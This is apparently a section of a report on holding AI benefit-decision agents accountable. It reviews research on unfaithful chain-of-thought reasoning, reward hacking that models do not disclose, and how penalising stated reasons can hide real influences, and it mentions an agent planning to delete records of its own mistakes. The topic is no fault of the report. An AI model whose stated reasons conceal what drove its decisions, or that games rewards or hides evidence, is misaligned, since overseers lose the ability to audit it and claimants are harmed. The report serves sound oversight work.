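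Researchers have barely tested whether people judge better under process accountability when nobody ever finds out the right answer. In every experiment that measured accuracy, they had some way to decide which answers were right, because they could not have compared the groups without one. The case for process accountability in such cases rests mainly on the argument that reviewers can still find errors such as misread dates and ignored letters.

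The office could make its work more like the tournament by having the doctors who examine random samples of claimants report within a few weeks, so that each official receives a score while still remembering the cases. The tournament suggests that such feedback would help, although a doctor's opinion is less certain than the fact that a missile was or was not tested.

### Which of these findings could apply to AI agents

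Many explanations for the experimental results depend on human feelings. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates thought that people under outcome accountability feel less in control, and that the resulting stress harms their judgement. Patil and colleagues report a related idea, that people under process accountability feel safe as long as they can defend their method. These explanations may not apply to an AI agent, which has no job to lose and no reputation among colleagues. The suggestion that participants did better when an interviewer seemed to respect them may not apply either.

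There is little evidence for the stress explanation, even in humans. Sluga found only one study that had measured stress, which was about the same under both kinds of accountability. Sluga also found almost no independent replications in this field. Since anxiety may not explain the human results, it would be a mistake to argue that outcome accountability suits AI agents because they don't get anxious.

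The finding about learning applies to an AI agent only if something in the agent changes. A forecaster who gets a bad score in October can try a new approach in November. If the office sends its agent a monthly accuracy report but nobody retrains it, changes its instructions or gives it a memory of past cases, the agent will decide next month's claims the same way it decided this month's. Rewarding an AI for its reasoning or its answers during training also differs from telling a person what a boss will ask about, so researchers have to test its effects on AI systems directly.

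The findings about people apply more directly to those around the agent, who all answer to someone. The head of disability claims may keep a failing agent running because admitting the failure would look bad. The supplier's engineers may work on whatever measure decides their bonus, and reviewers may approve a well-written refusal because they find its reasons persuasive. The office can choose what these people are held accountable for.

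## Whether an AI's stated reasons show why it acted

An official who approves an AI agent's refusal of a claim because the refusal letter is persuasive has checked only what the agent wrote. The reasons in the letter may all be accurate and relevant but have played no part in the decision. The claimant could then answer them all and still be refused again, because the letter left out what had counted against her. Process accountability based on an AI's written reasons therefore works only as far as those reasons are faithful, meaning that they reflect what actually led to the decision. Researchers have developed ways to test this.

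### Changing something that should not matter

Most current language models can write a chain of thought, a passage of step-by-step reasoning that comes before the answer. To test whether this reasoning shows why the model gave its answer, researchers change something in the input that should not affect the answer. If the answer changes, they check whether the reasoning mentions what they altered. They test it indirectly because nobody can yet read the process that produced the answer from the model's numerical weights.

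The benefits office could test its agent in this way. Suppose it takes 500 files that the agent approved, adds a note to each that a manager thinks the claimant is exaggerating, and runs the agent again. The agent now refuses 60 of the claims, and its reasoning mentions the manager's opinion in 24 of them. The usual measure is

faithfulness rate = influenced decisions whose reasoning admits the influence / all influenced decisions

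which here is 24 / 60, or 40%. In the other 36 refusals, the agent cited something else, such as an old medical report. The 440 claims that it still approved don't count, because the note did not change them. The office should also rerun the 500 files without the note. If the agent refuses ten of them anyway, about ten of the 60 refusals probably had nothing to do with the manager, and the reasoning was right to leave the note out.

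Turpin, Michael, Perez and Bowman made this kind of test well known with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 worked examples in which the right answer was always (A), followed by a new question. In another version, they told the model which answer the user favoured. The models often switched to the suggested answer and justified it on other grounds. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. Turpin and colleagues read 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, and only one mentioned the bias.

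Many people hoped that models trained to reason at length before answering would explain themselves more honestly. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two such models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, using six kinds of hint. When a model switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so length is not a sign that reasoning is complete. The researchers also trained a model in settings where a planted flaw in the scoring rewarded wrong answers. The model learned to exploit the flaw nearly every time, but in most of these settings its reasoning mentioned the flaw less than 2% of the time.

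### Newer measurements

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the hint test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Each of the 498 questions came with hints that pointed to a wrong answer, and the hints changed 10,276 answers. Young then used a language model to judge whether the reasoning mentioned relying on the hint.

| What the prompt told the model | Influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledged the hint |
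|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer is correct | 53.9% |
| Data tags attached to the question give this answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

The overall rate was 69.7%. It ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not do consistently better.

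The low rate in the first row matters for appeals. If the benefits office asks its agent to reconsider a claim and the file shows the agent's earlier refusal, that refusal may influence the new decision without appearing in the stated reasons. The office could avoid this by removing the earlier decision from the file.

Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost twice Anthropic's figure, but this does not show that the model had improved. Young used more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the model may have changed since the earlier test. A second scoring method gave 82.6% for the same answers that the first had scored at 69.7%. It accepted any matching keyword as an acknowledgement and sent only unclear cases to a panel of models. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) therefore recommends reporting a range and warns against comparing rates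 from different papers.

Young also counted keywords separately in the reasoning and in the final answer that a user would read. When a hint influenced the answer, the model mentioned it in the reasoning about 87.5% of the time, but in the final answer only 28.6% of the time. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets the gap as suppression, though a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. An office that kept only its refusal letters would therefore lose much of the evidence about what had influenced the refusals.

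Hint tests can reveal only influences that the researchers thought to plant. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked a broader question: does a model's explanation help someone predict what the model will do in a similar case? They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, short descriptions of patients, employees and moral dilemmas. Other models then predicted each model's answer to a slightly different description, first without its explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

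gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the explanation removes 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, a gain of 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%, so their explanations contained information about how they would decide.

But between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the next answer wrong. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. A reviewer who read only the first explanation would have no reason to suspect that gender mattered. Since each model answered each question only once, some reversals may have been due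 to chance.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated the search for influences that nobody had planted. Their system looks for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations, edits the prompt in several ways and runs each version 30 times. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a short computer function in 26 of 30 runs. The parameter names "max" and "min" had misled it, since it made the mistake only once after the system renamed them "a" and "b". An investigation costs about $1 to $2, so the benefits office could afford one for every refusal that a tribunal overturns. Testing edits is currently more reliable than looking inside the model, since three tools that read a model's internal activity did not help other models predict the effects of such edits.

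These results may not carry over to disability claims. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that faithfulness tests with a known right answer are still specific to particular tasks. A rate measured on quiz questions is weak evidence of how the office's own agent handles medical files.

### Reasoning that produces the answer and reasoning that follows it

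A model may write its reasoning because it needs the intermediate steps, much as a person needs paper to multiply two long numbers. It may also settle on an answer first and then write an argument for it, and the two kinds of text can look the same.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether the written reasoning of two models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, showed when they had settled on an answer. They stopped the models partway through their reasoning and made them answer immediately. They also trained a probe, a small program that predicts the final answer from a model's internal activity, and had a third model read the unfinished reasoning and report whether it had indicated an answer yet. On easier questions, which mostly required recalling a fact, the probe could often predict the final answer near the start, long before the third model could identify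 it from the text. On graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek-R1's internal answer and its written reasoning developed together. The difference between easier and harder questions was less clear for GPT-OSS-120B, and some of its reasoning on the harder questions also came after it had settled on an answer.

Other researchers have found both patterns. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026), a model's final answer generally became more probable as the researchers supplied more of its reasoning, as it should if the model uses the reasoning. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), the researchers could predict a model's answer before it had written any reasoning. When they altered its internal activity to push it towards a wrong answer, the model sometimes stated false facts to support that answer and sometimes stated true facts from which its conclusion did not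 follow.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises earlier work as showing that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task well. This gives the benefits office some idea of when to trust its agent's stated reasons. If a claim turns on adding up periods of illness from five medical reports, the agent probably needs the steps it writes. If the file resembles thousands of earlier refusals, the agent may settle on a refusal before it writes its reasons. The office could test this by having the agent decide 100 claims without any reasoning. If it reaches the same decision as it does with reasoning in 98 of them, the written reasoning makes little difference to the decisions.

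That would not prove the reasons false. An experienced doctor may recognise a disease at a glance and then correctly list the symptoms that gave it away. A model can also need most of its stated reasoning to reach a decision and still leave out the deciding factor. Timing can therefore suggest where to check, but the office still has to change the facts of the claim and see whether the decision changes with them.

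### Reasons derived from formal rules

Another approach is to have a separate program make the decision instead of the language model. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (September 2026) describes VERDICT, a system that decides whether a patient qualifies for a clinical trial. A language model first translates the trial's entry rules and the patient's record into logical conditions, such as "age is at least 18" or "platelet count is at least 100,000". A solver, a program that checks whether the conditions can all be true together, then makes the decision.

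The solver's steps supply the reasons. The system marks each fact as found in the record, filled in under a stated policy, or unknown. It also produces a counterfactual explanation, for example that a patient would qualify if her platelet count rose above the limit. A language model then puts all this into ordinary English.

The researchers compared VERDICT with systems in which a language model made the decision itself. They asked each system which obstacles had led it to reject a patient, edited the record to remove them, and ran the system again. If the stated obstacles were the real ones, the patient should now qualify. The decision changed in only 26.6% to 65.0% of cases across the systems. A clinician who checked a sample of the edited records found about 80% of the edits valid, so the systems were sometimes right not to change their decisions. Even if all the invalid edits were among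 the unchanged decisions, excluding them would raise the range only to about 33% to 81%. In some of the remaining failures, the system may have listed real obstacles but left out others. A patient who addressed only the listed obstacles would still be rejected.

With VERDICT, changing the stated conditions always reverses the decision, because the solver calculates both the conditions and the decision from the same rules. This guarantee covers only the formal version of the case. If the language model misreads the patient's record, the solver will apply the rules correctly to a false fact.

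VERDICT was also the most accurate system in the comparison. With GPT-5-mini, it agreed with the official labels on about 84% of 363 pairs of patients and trials. The researchers traced all 59 disagreements.

| Source of the disagreement | Cases |
|---|---|
| VERDICT filled in missing patient information differently from the labels | 31 |
| The label reflected whether the trial was relevant, not strict eligibility | 14 |
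| The language model misread or mistranslated the text | 10 |
| A rule required something that nobody could check from the record | 3 |
| The trial description was incomplete | 1 |

So most of the disagreements were about what to assume when the record is missing a fact, which logic can't settle. VERDICT at least states its assumption, so a doctor can correct it. Systems that rely on a language model to apply these assumptions are less dependable. Even when the researchers gave them the policy separately for each missing fact, they reached the decision the policy required only 71% to 81% of the time.

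A clinician compared explanations without knowing which system had produced each one. The clinician preferred VERDICT's in 13 of 16 cases against one rival, with three ties, and in 11 of 16 against another. Only one person judged the explanations, and the patient records were synthetic, with less clutter and contradiction than real ones.

Much of disability law would fit this design badly. A solver could apply a rule that a claimant must be unable to sit for more than an hour, but a language model would still have to decide from three doctors' conflicting reports how long she can sit. The refusal would follow from the figure the model chose, but the letter would not show why the model relied on one doctor's report over the others. The design would narrow the dispute to that figure, which the claimant could contest and the office could test by adding or removing each report to see whether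 the figure changes.

### How people explain their own decisions

Long before anyone tested language models, psychologists found that the reasons people give for their choices can differ from what influenced them. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson reported asking 52 shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it could have influenced them when the researchers asked.

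Nisbett and Wilson also found that outsiders who read only a description of an experiment often guessed the same influences that participants reported. They concluded that people often explain their own actions by applying a common theory about why anyone would act that way, without observing their own minds. Newell and Shanks objected in 2014 that the stockings experiment may not show this. Someone who compares each pair with the previous one and slightly favours the newer one could honestly report a judgement of quality, even though the order of comparison shaped that judgement.

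Choice-blindness experiments are harder to dismiss, because people in them give reasons for a choice they never made. In 2005, Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. Sometimes the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked why the person had chosen it. People noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed one, they explained the choice, and some praised features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. In 2012, Hall and colleagues secretly reversed statements on a questionnaire about moral opinions that people had just completed. Of 160 people, 69% accepted at least one reversed statement as their own view, and many argued for it.

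Young's and Nisbett and Wilson's results don't show that AI reasons are more faithful than people's. Young's models acknowledged most hints, while Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers never mentioned position, but the hints were written sentences, which are much easier to notice than the order of objects on a table. When Turpin and colleagues used less obvious cues, the models almost never mentioned them either. No experiment has yet given officials and AI agents the same test on the same benefit claims, so nobody can say whose reasons are more faithful in that work.

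One result slightly favours AI models over people. Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanation helped predict its behaviour more than an explanation from another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was more capable. Nisbett and Wilson's human participants had no such clear advantage over outsiders.

An AI agent's stated reasons are easier to test than an official's, because the office can rerun the agent with one fact changed. If the office sent 200 officials matching files with different names, it could learn whether names affect their decisions on average, but not which officials had given false reasons. Rerunning the agent lets the office test the reason given for a single refusal.

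### Training on each step or on the final answer

The faithfulness of a model's reasoning depends partly on its training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, and training makes the higher-reward answers more likely. Developers can base the reward on the final answer alone, which resembles outcome accountability, or on each step of the reasoning, which resembles process accountability.

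Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared the two approaches on school arithmetic. They trained one version of their model on its own solutions that reached the right answer, and another to imitate complete solutions written by people, which they counted as training on the process. They then had people check the reasoning behind correct answers.

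| Training | Wrong final answers | Correct answers with a mistake in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Full human solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |

The two versions gave almost equally accurate answers, but the one trained on final answers made more mistakes in its working. In one solution, it stated that "there are 2 days in a day" but still correctly worked out that someone uses 12 face masks in two days. Reviewers disagreed about many of the steps, so it is uncertain how many more mistakes this version made.

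The researchers also trained reward models, separate models that score solutions. When a reward model was trained only on whether final answers were right, its scores matched people's judgements of the steps more closely than they matched the final-answer labels. Using its scores in training reduced the reasoning mistakes to 5.5%. Uesato and colleagues warned that this may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. By contrast, an assistant that learns from customers' satisfaction ratings could raise those ratings by manipulating the customers.

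Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, used harder mathematics and far more feedback. People labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as right, wrong or neutral, and a reward model learned to predict the labels. Its score for a solution was the probability that every step was right:

score = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

where *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities for the individual steps. A ten-step solution with a 95% chance of being right at each step scores only about 60%. The researchers had another model write many solutions to each problem and let the reward model choose one. On recent science and mathematics exams, it chose a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers. They did not use either reward model to train the model that wrote the solutions, so the experiment shows that step labels help to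 recognise good solutions, not that they make a model reason better.

Neither experiment measured faithfulness, because a person who labels a step as correct has checked the arithmetic, not whether the step led to the answer. Uesato and colleagues acknowledged this, noting that most of a model's reasoning may happen in its internal activity.

Since 2025, developers of leading reasoning models have relied heavily in training on final results that software can check, such as a mathematical answer or whether a program passes its tests. Companies with closed models publish little about their methods, but *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes one version in detail. DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero for correct answers and for putting its reasoning in the right place, but did not otherwise constrain the content of the reasoning. R1-Zero's score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek avoided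 reward models for these tasks, including ones that score each step, because it had found that the models being trained learn to exploit them. For R1, it added a reward for keeping to one language and, on general requests, a safety reward based on both the reasoning and the answer.

Checking results is harder for AI agents. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) says it is often unclear whether a single action by an agent was right, so developers have to estimate this from the eventual outcome. A developer who wanted to reward the benefits agent for each good step, such as asking for another examination, might still need to know which decisions turned out to be correct.

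Rewarding an AI's reasoning for how it looks can make it less truthful. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* says developers may do this without meaning to (CoT stands for chain of thought). The article adds that Anthropic's safety claims did not rely much on readable reasoning.

### Penalising an AI system for what it writes

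People who try to hold an AI system to account by penalising bad reasons may remove those reasons from its stated reasoning without changing its decisions. Suppose that the office's instructions to its agent mention a budget shortfall, and that this causes 100 refusals. The agent's stated reasoning mentions the shortfall in 70 of them. The ministry fines the supplier €1,000 for every refusal whose reasoning mentions the budget, and the supplier responds by training the agent until its reasoning no longer does. The fines fall from €70,000 to nothing, but the shortfall may still be causing all 100 refusals, and the office has lost its evidence of this.

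The ministry could instead have the auditor run the same claims with and without the budget figures, and fine the supplier for each decision that changes. The supplier then gains nothing by hiding the influence. Any mention of the budget in the agent's reasoning helps the auditor decide what to test, so the ministry has good reason not to penalise the mention. When the auditor confirms the problem, the office can remove the budget from the agent's instructions and run the claims again to see whether the refusals stop.

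Fining the supplier for errors that a reviewer can check against the file is safer than fining it for reasoning that seems shallow or uncaring, which gives the supplier a reason to improve the prose. If the agent cites a scan from 2019 when the file holds one from 2025, the letter is wrong whether or not the old scan affected the decision, and the supplier can avoid the fine by getting the dates right.

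An office sometimes has to act before it can test whether an agent's stated reasoning is faithful. If the reasoning describes a plan to delete the records of the agent's mistakes, the office should stop the agent at once. It can do this without training the agent to write something else. The office should also ask the supplier whether any reward in training depended on the reasoning, because that affects how much a month of logs with nothing alarming in them should reassure it.

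## How soon and how well results can be measured

If the benefits office can't rely on its agent's stated reasons, it can judge the agent by its results instead. But some results arrive years late or never, and the office may also find that it has measured the wrong thing.

### What nobody sees in bail decisions

After an arrest in New York City, a judge often has to decide whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. State law told judges to consider only the risk that the defendant would not return to court. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues asked whether an algorithm could assess that risk better than judges did.

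Court records show which released defendants missed court, but they can't show whether jailed defendants would have missed it if released. This is the problem of selective labels, and careless use of the records makes it worse. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) points out that jailed defendants appear in court because they are detained. An algorithm trained on those appearances could learn to rate the defendants whom judges trusted least as the most likely to appear.

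Kleinberg and colleagues relied on the fact that some judges are more lenient than others. The courts assigned cases more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants.

| | Released | Missed court |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 900 | 135 |
| Strict judge | 800 | 104 |
| Lenient judge's releases, without the 100 that the algorithm rates riskiest | 800 | 95 |

The algorithm and the strict judge each release 800 people, but fewer of the algorithm's 800 miss court. These results are all known, because the lenient judge released everyone in the last row. However, this method can only test an algorithm that is stricter than the lenient judge, because it can't show whether the 100 people the lenient judge jailed would have missed court if released.

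The study's best-known figures required more guesswork. In one simulation, the algorithm cut crime (mainly missed court dates) by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. These estimates assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. But a judge may have noticed something in the courtroom that the records leave out, so the researchers also checked how much the gains would shrink if the jailed defendants were riskier. According to *Confronting Label Indeterminacy*, every method of filling in such missing outcomes depends on assumptions that nobody can verify.

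*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, later used related methods to study judges who overrule an algorithm. It found that 90% of the judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. A court could not have told the two groups apart without a way to account for the missing results.

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the same gap appears wherever earlier decisions screen people in or out. The benefits office has one agent rather than dozens of judges, so it would have to create the variation itself. It could approve a small random share of the claims the agent would have refused and see how those people do at the two-year review. But it would then be paying some people who don't qualify, and claimants who were still refused might object to a lottery.

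### When the measured result is the wrong one

An American hospital used a commercial score to choose patients for a programme that offered extra nursing and appointments to people with complex illnesses. The score predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year, as a proxy for how much care the patient would need. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) checked the score against the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients.

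The score predicted costs well. Among patients with the highest 5% of scores, average annual costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But at the score that led to automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than White patients with the same number of conditions, partly because they had less access to care, so an accurate forecast of costs understated their needs. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients with sicker Black patients until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This would have raised the Black share of automatic enrolments from 17.7% to 46.5%.

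Proxy error is the gap between the result measured and the result that matters. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the score would have passed a conventional validation, because cost is a reliable measure of how much care people use. More data of the same kind would not have helped. When the researchers trained new models on the hospital's own records, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group in a model that predicted cost and 26.7% in one that predicted chronic conditions. The business school Chicago Booth reports that the manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers on a version that combined cost with health and reduced the bias by 86% on one measure.

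Supporters of outcome accountability can fairly reply that the researchers found the fault by measuring results. But the researchers first had to realise that they should measure health, and a plain statement of the selection criterion could have prompted that thought. A doctor who read "we selected patients by expected cost" might have objected without seeing any data.

The benefits office, too, could use a proxy, the share of refusals that a tribunal overturns. This figure costs nothing to collect, but it falls both when the agent improves and when refusal letters discourage more people from appealing.

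### How many decisions the office has to check

If 200 of the 400 appeals in a year succeeded and the tribunal is always right, at least 200 of the agent's 4,000 refusals were wrong, an error rate of 5%. If all 3,600 refusals that nobody appealed were also wrong, the rate was 95% (3,800 / 4,000). Neither extreme is likely, but the appeals alone can't rule out any figure in between.

Now suppose that doctors re-decide 400 refusals chosen at random and find 40 wrong. The estimated error rate is 10%, with a margin of error of

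1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 / 400) ≈ 0.03

or about three percentage points either way. The office can now be fairly confident that between 280 and 520 of its 4,000 refusals were wrong. The doctors looked at no more cases than the tribunal did, but they learned far more about the agent because chance, not the claimants, selected the cases. They could also finish within weeks.

A larger sample would narrow the margin of error but would not correct the doctors' own mistakes. If they wrongly reject one correct refusal in twenty, even a perfect agent will seem to have an error rate of 5%. Some claimants' health will also have changed since then, so the doctors should base their verdicts on each person's health when the agent decided.

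Comparing two good systems takes many more cases. Suppose one version of the agent gets 5% of its decisions wrong and another gets 3% wrong. The office would need to check about 1,500 decisions from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, with a 5% risk of reporting a difference in either direction when there is none. It could reduce the work by running both versions on the same claims and sending the doctors only those on which the versions disagree, since the others can't affect the comparison.

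### Seven objections to scoring accuracy

Tetlock and Mellers list seven common objections to scoring the accuracy of intelligence analysts. They report that supporters of outcome accountability see ways to deal with these objections, but the paper doesn't go through the replies one by one. The table gives a possible reply to each.

| Objection | Example | Possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| People acted on a sound prediction and prevented it from coming true | Experts warned that computers would fail on 1 January 2000, so companies repaired them | Compare companies that made repairs with companies that did little |
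| People acted on an unsound prediction and made it come true | An army treats a neutral group as Taliban supporters, and the group turns to the Taliban | Withhold a random share of predictions from the people who would act on them, where this is safe |
| An unforeseeable event made a sound analysis look wrong | A healthy president, expected to stay in office, dies in an accident | Score many predictions |
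| An unforeseeable event made a far-fetched theory look right | The same accident fulfils a crank's prophecy | Score many predictions |
| The deadline was arbitrary | The Soviet Union broke up in three years, not between five and ten | Ask for a probability for each of several dates |
| The prediction depended on a policy that nobody adopted | An analyst predicts the effect of sanctions that never happen | Look for similar cases with sanctions, or leave the prediction unscored |
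| The analyst chose the safer mistake | An analyst overstates a threat because understating it would be worse | Agree beforehand how much each error costs, and ask for honest probabilities |

Luck matters less as predictions accumulate, unless one event, such as a pandemic, affects them all at once. People can agree in advance on deadlines and on how serious different errors are. Judging by results is harder when the decision itself changes or hides the result. Suppose the benefits agent predicts that a claimant will never work again, so the office approves her claim and offers no help with finding a job. If she is still out of work two years later, the prediction will look correct, but the lack of help may have kept her out of work.

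Scores also depend on how hard the task is. Tetlock and Mellers point out that anyone can forecast summer weather in Phoenix accurately by predicting no rain every day. An agent that gets 90% of claims right may have added nothing if a one-line rule would have done as well, so the office should test such a rule on the same claims. Even limited scoring may be worthwhile, because a single round of feedback has substantially improved people's calibration in experiments.

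### How long three benefit scandals lasted

Many officials and claimants had reason to suspect errors in the three schemes below long before the governments changed them.

| Scheme | First wrong decisions | Practice changed | Delay | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS, Michigan | October 2013 | August 2015 | Almost 2 years | About 40,000 people in the cases later reviewed |
| Robodebt, Australia | 2015 | November 2019 | About 4 years | Refunds on about 470,000 debts |
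| Childcare benefits, Netherlands | About 2005 | October 2019 | About 14 years | At least 26,000 parents |

Michigan used an automated system called MiDAS to detect fraud by people claiming unemployment benefits. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* reports that the state later admitted nobody had double-checked the computer's conclusions and the state had imposed large penalties automatically. The State of Michigan's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer determined fraud cases* (2017) says the agency began having trained staff review every potential fraud case in August 2015.

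Estimates of MiDAS's error rate varied with the cases people examined. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) cites the state auditor's finding that only 8% of the fraud accusations that people appealed were confirmed. That figure could have exaggerated the problem, since innocent people have more reason to appeal. But when the agency reviewed about 22,000 accusations made by the computer alone, it found 93% were wrong. It then began reviewing about 28,000 cases in which staff had played some part. The State of Michigan's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that the agency had reversed 47.5% of those it had reviewed that year. If that rate held for the rest, about two thirds of all the accusations were wrong.

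A demand for reasons would almost certainly have exposed MiDAS sooner. Carr (2024) writes in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that when people challenged the accusations, neither the agency nor the state could produce evidence for them. But according to Open Minds, many people could not appeal in time because the agency had not notified them properly. Checking 20 random accusations that the computer had made alone would also have worked, because about 19 would have been wrong. Michigan could have found its problem in an afternoon, while the office in the earlier example needs thousands of cases to tell a 3% error rate from a 5% one.

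Robodebt was an Australian scheme for recovering welfare payments. It took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. If the result differed from what the person had reported, the scheme often treated the difference as a debt. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and truthfully reported no income while on benefits. The calculation would assign her A$1,000 for every fortnight, including those when she earned nothing, and so produce a debt she didn't owe.

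Examining the reasons exposed Robodebt's fault early, because anyone who saw this calculation could find it. Government lawyers warned as early as 2014 that averaging might be unlawful, and in March 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled that it did not prove a debt. The government didn't appeal, the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, and the ruling had no consequences beyond the individual case. The government stopped using averaging as the sole basis for debts only in November 2019, when it faced a case in the Federal Court, and agreed the following year to refund A$721 million.

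In the Netherlands, the tax authority accused parents of childcare benefit fraud and often demanded back a whole year's benefit because of a missing document or a small unpaid contribution. Many owed tens of thousands of euros. In August 2017, the national ombudsman criticised how the authority had treated 232 families, three years after it had stopped their payments. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

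Explaining the decisions would have exposed only part of the Dutch problem. The authority used a risk model to select applications for checks, and one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was Dutch. Officials who checked the selected applications were not told why the model had picked them, so a duty to explain the selection could have revealed the use of nationality years earlier. But the authority justified the huge repayments by its reading of the law, which the country's highest administrative court accepted until October 2019. A parent could have received a clear and accurate explanation and still lost her case. Measuring what the repayments did to families would have been a better test of the repayment rule.

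All three governments could easily count the money they demanded, but each false accusation increased that total. An office that measured its success by the total would have counted false accusations as progress.

### Work that is hard to score

Someone can eventually check whether a person owed money, but even experts may disagree about what a good result would be for much of the work that companies now give to AI agents. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested models both on work with checkable results and on work where experts may disagree about the results. They did this for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

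On tasks with checkable answers, mostly in software, the length of task that models can complete is doubling every few months. Models are also improving on hard-to-score tasks, but they lag behind on these. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two hard-to-score tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

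One reason for the gap is that developers can train a model by rewarding correct answers only if they can tell which are correct. This is harder when success is vague or takes a long time to confirm, as with choosing a research direction. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* warns that the recent acceleration it measured may not extend to work that is harder to verify. A model's record on checkable tasks is therefore weaker evidence about the tasks an office most needs help judging. For example, a model that can complete a day's programming may still be poor at deciding how much someone's pain limits her.

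Measurements can be uncertain even for checkable tasks. METR rates a task's difficulty by how long people take to do it. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler found that the time horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times could make the task lengths 2.3 times too long or too short. Similarly, the benefits office might trust its doctors more on whether the agent is improving than on its exact error rate. If the same doctors are a little too strict every year, the trend will still be roughly right.

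### Decisions that can and cannot be undone

The office can wait longer for results if it can undo the decision. It can stop payments it approved by mistake, but a claimant it wrongly refused may have lost her home by the time it pays her the missing money. Carr describes people accused by MiDAS who went through foreclosure and bankruptcy and still fail credit checks, although the state has refunded what it took. Strict liability can make someone pay for such losses, but it doesn't give people back their homes.

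For decisions that it can easily reverse, the office can reasonably act first and learn from the results. For the others, it needs evidence beforehand. A further check before the agent acts is worthwhile if

*p* × *H* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the check prevents a wrong decision, *H* is the harm that can't be repaired later, and *c* is the cost of the check, including any delay. Suppose *p* is 1% and a check costs €50. If a wrong refusal would cause €500 of lasting harm, the check prevents only €5 of harm on average. If it could cost a family its home, at a loss of €20,000, the check prevents €200 and is worth doing. The office can also make decisions easier to reverse, for example by continuing existing payments during an appeal. A company whose agent manages files could have it move them to a recoverable folder for a month before deleting them.

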